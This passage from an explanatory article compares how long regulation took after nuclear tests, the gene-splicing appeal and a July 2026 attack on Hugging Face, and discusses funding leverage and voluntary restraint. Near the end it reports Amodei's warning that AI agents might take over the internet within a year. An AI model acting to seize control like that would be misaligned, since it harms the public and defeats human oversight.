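| **Nuclear tests** | Castle Bravo, March 1954 | November 1958 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed August 1963 | 9 years and 5 months |
| **Gene-splicing** | The Berg committee's appeal, July 1974 | July 1974 | US National Institutes of Health guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
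| **Advanced AI** | The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | August 2026 | No new federal rule by early December 2026 | Nearly 5 months so far |

How long the gene-splicing rules took depends on the starting point. They took five years if counted from 1971, when Berg postponed his own experiment. AI companies already had to follow some binding rules before July 2026, including California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act, but legislators wrote those before the attack, so they are not a response to it.

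The gene-splicing guidelines came quickly in part because the National Institutes of Health funded much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, and Congress considered bills to cover everyone but passed none. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no single agency can impose rules on them by controlling their funding. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

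Politically, AI looks more like nuclear testing, which American military leaders wanted to continue because they feared the Soviet Union would catch up. Amodei similarly rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The voluntary halt to testing lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961.

AI companies halted some work within weeks of their warning, while the nuclear powers took more than four years. But AI may also leave less time to act. A new federal rule that took as long as the gene-splicing guidelines would arrive in June 2028. Amodei warned in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be by September 2027. He was expressing a worry, not reporting a measurement, but if he is even roughly right, people would have to rely on voluntary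 restraint for at least nine months after agents gained that ability.
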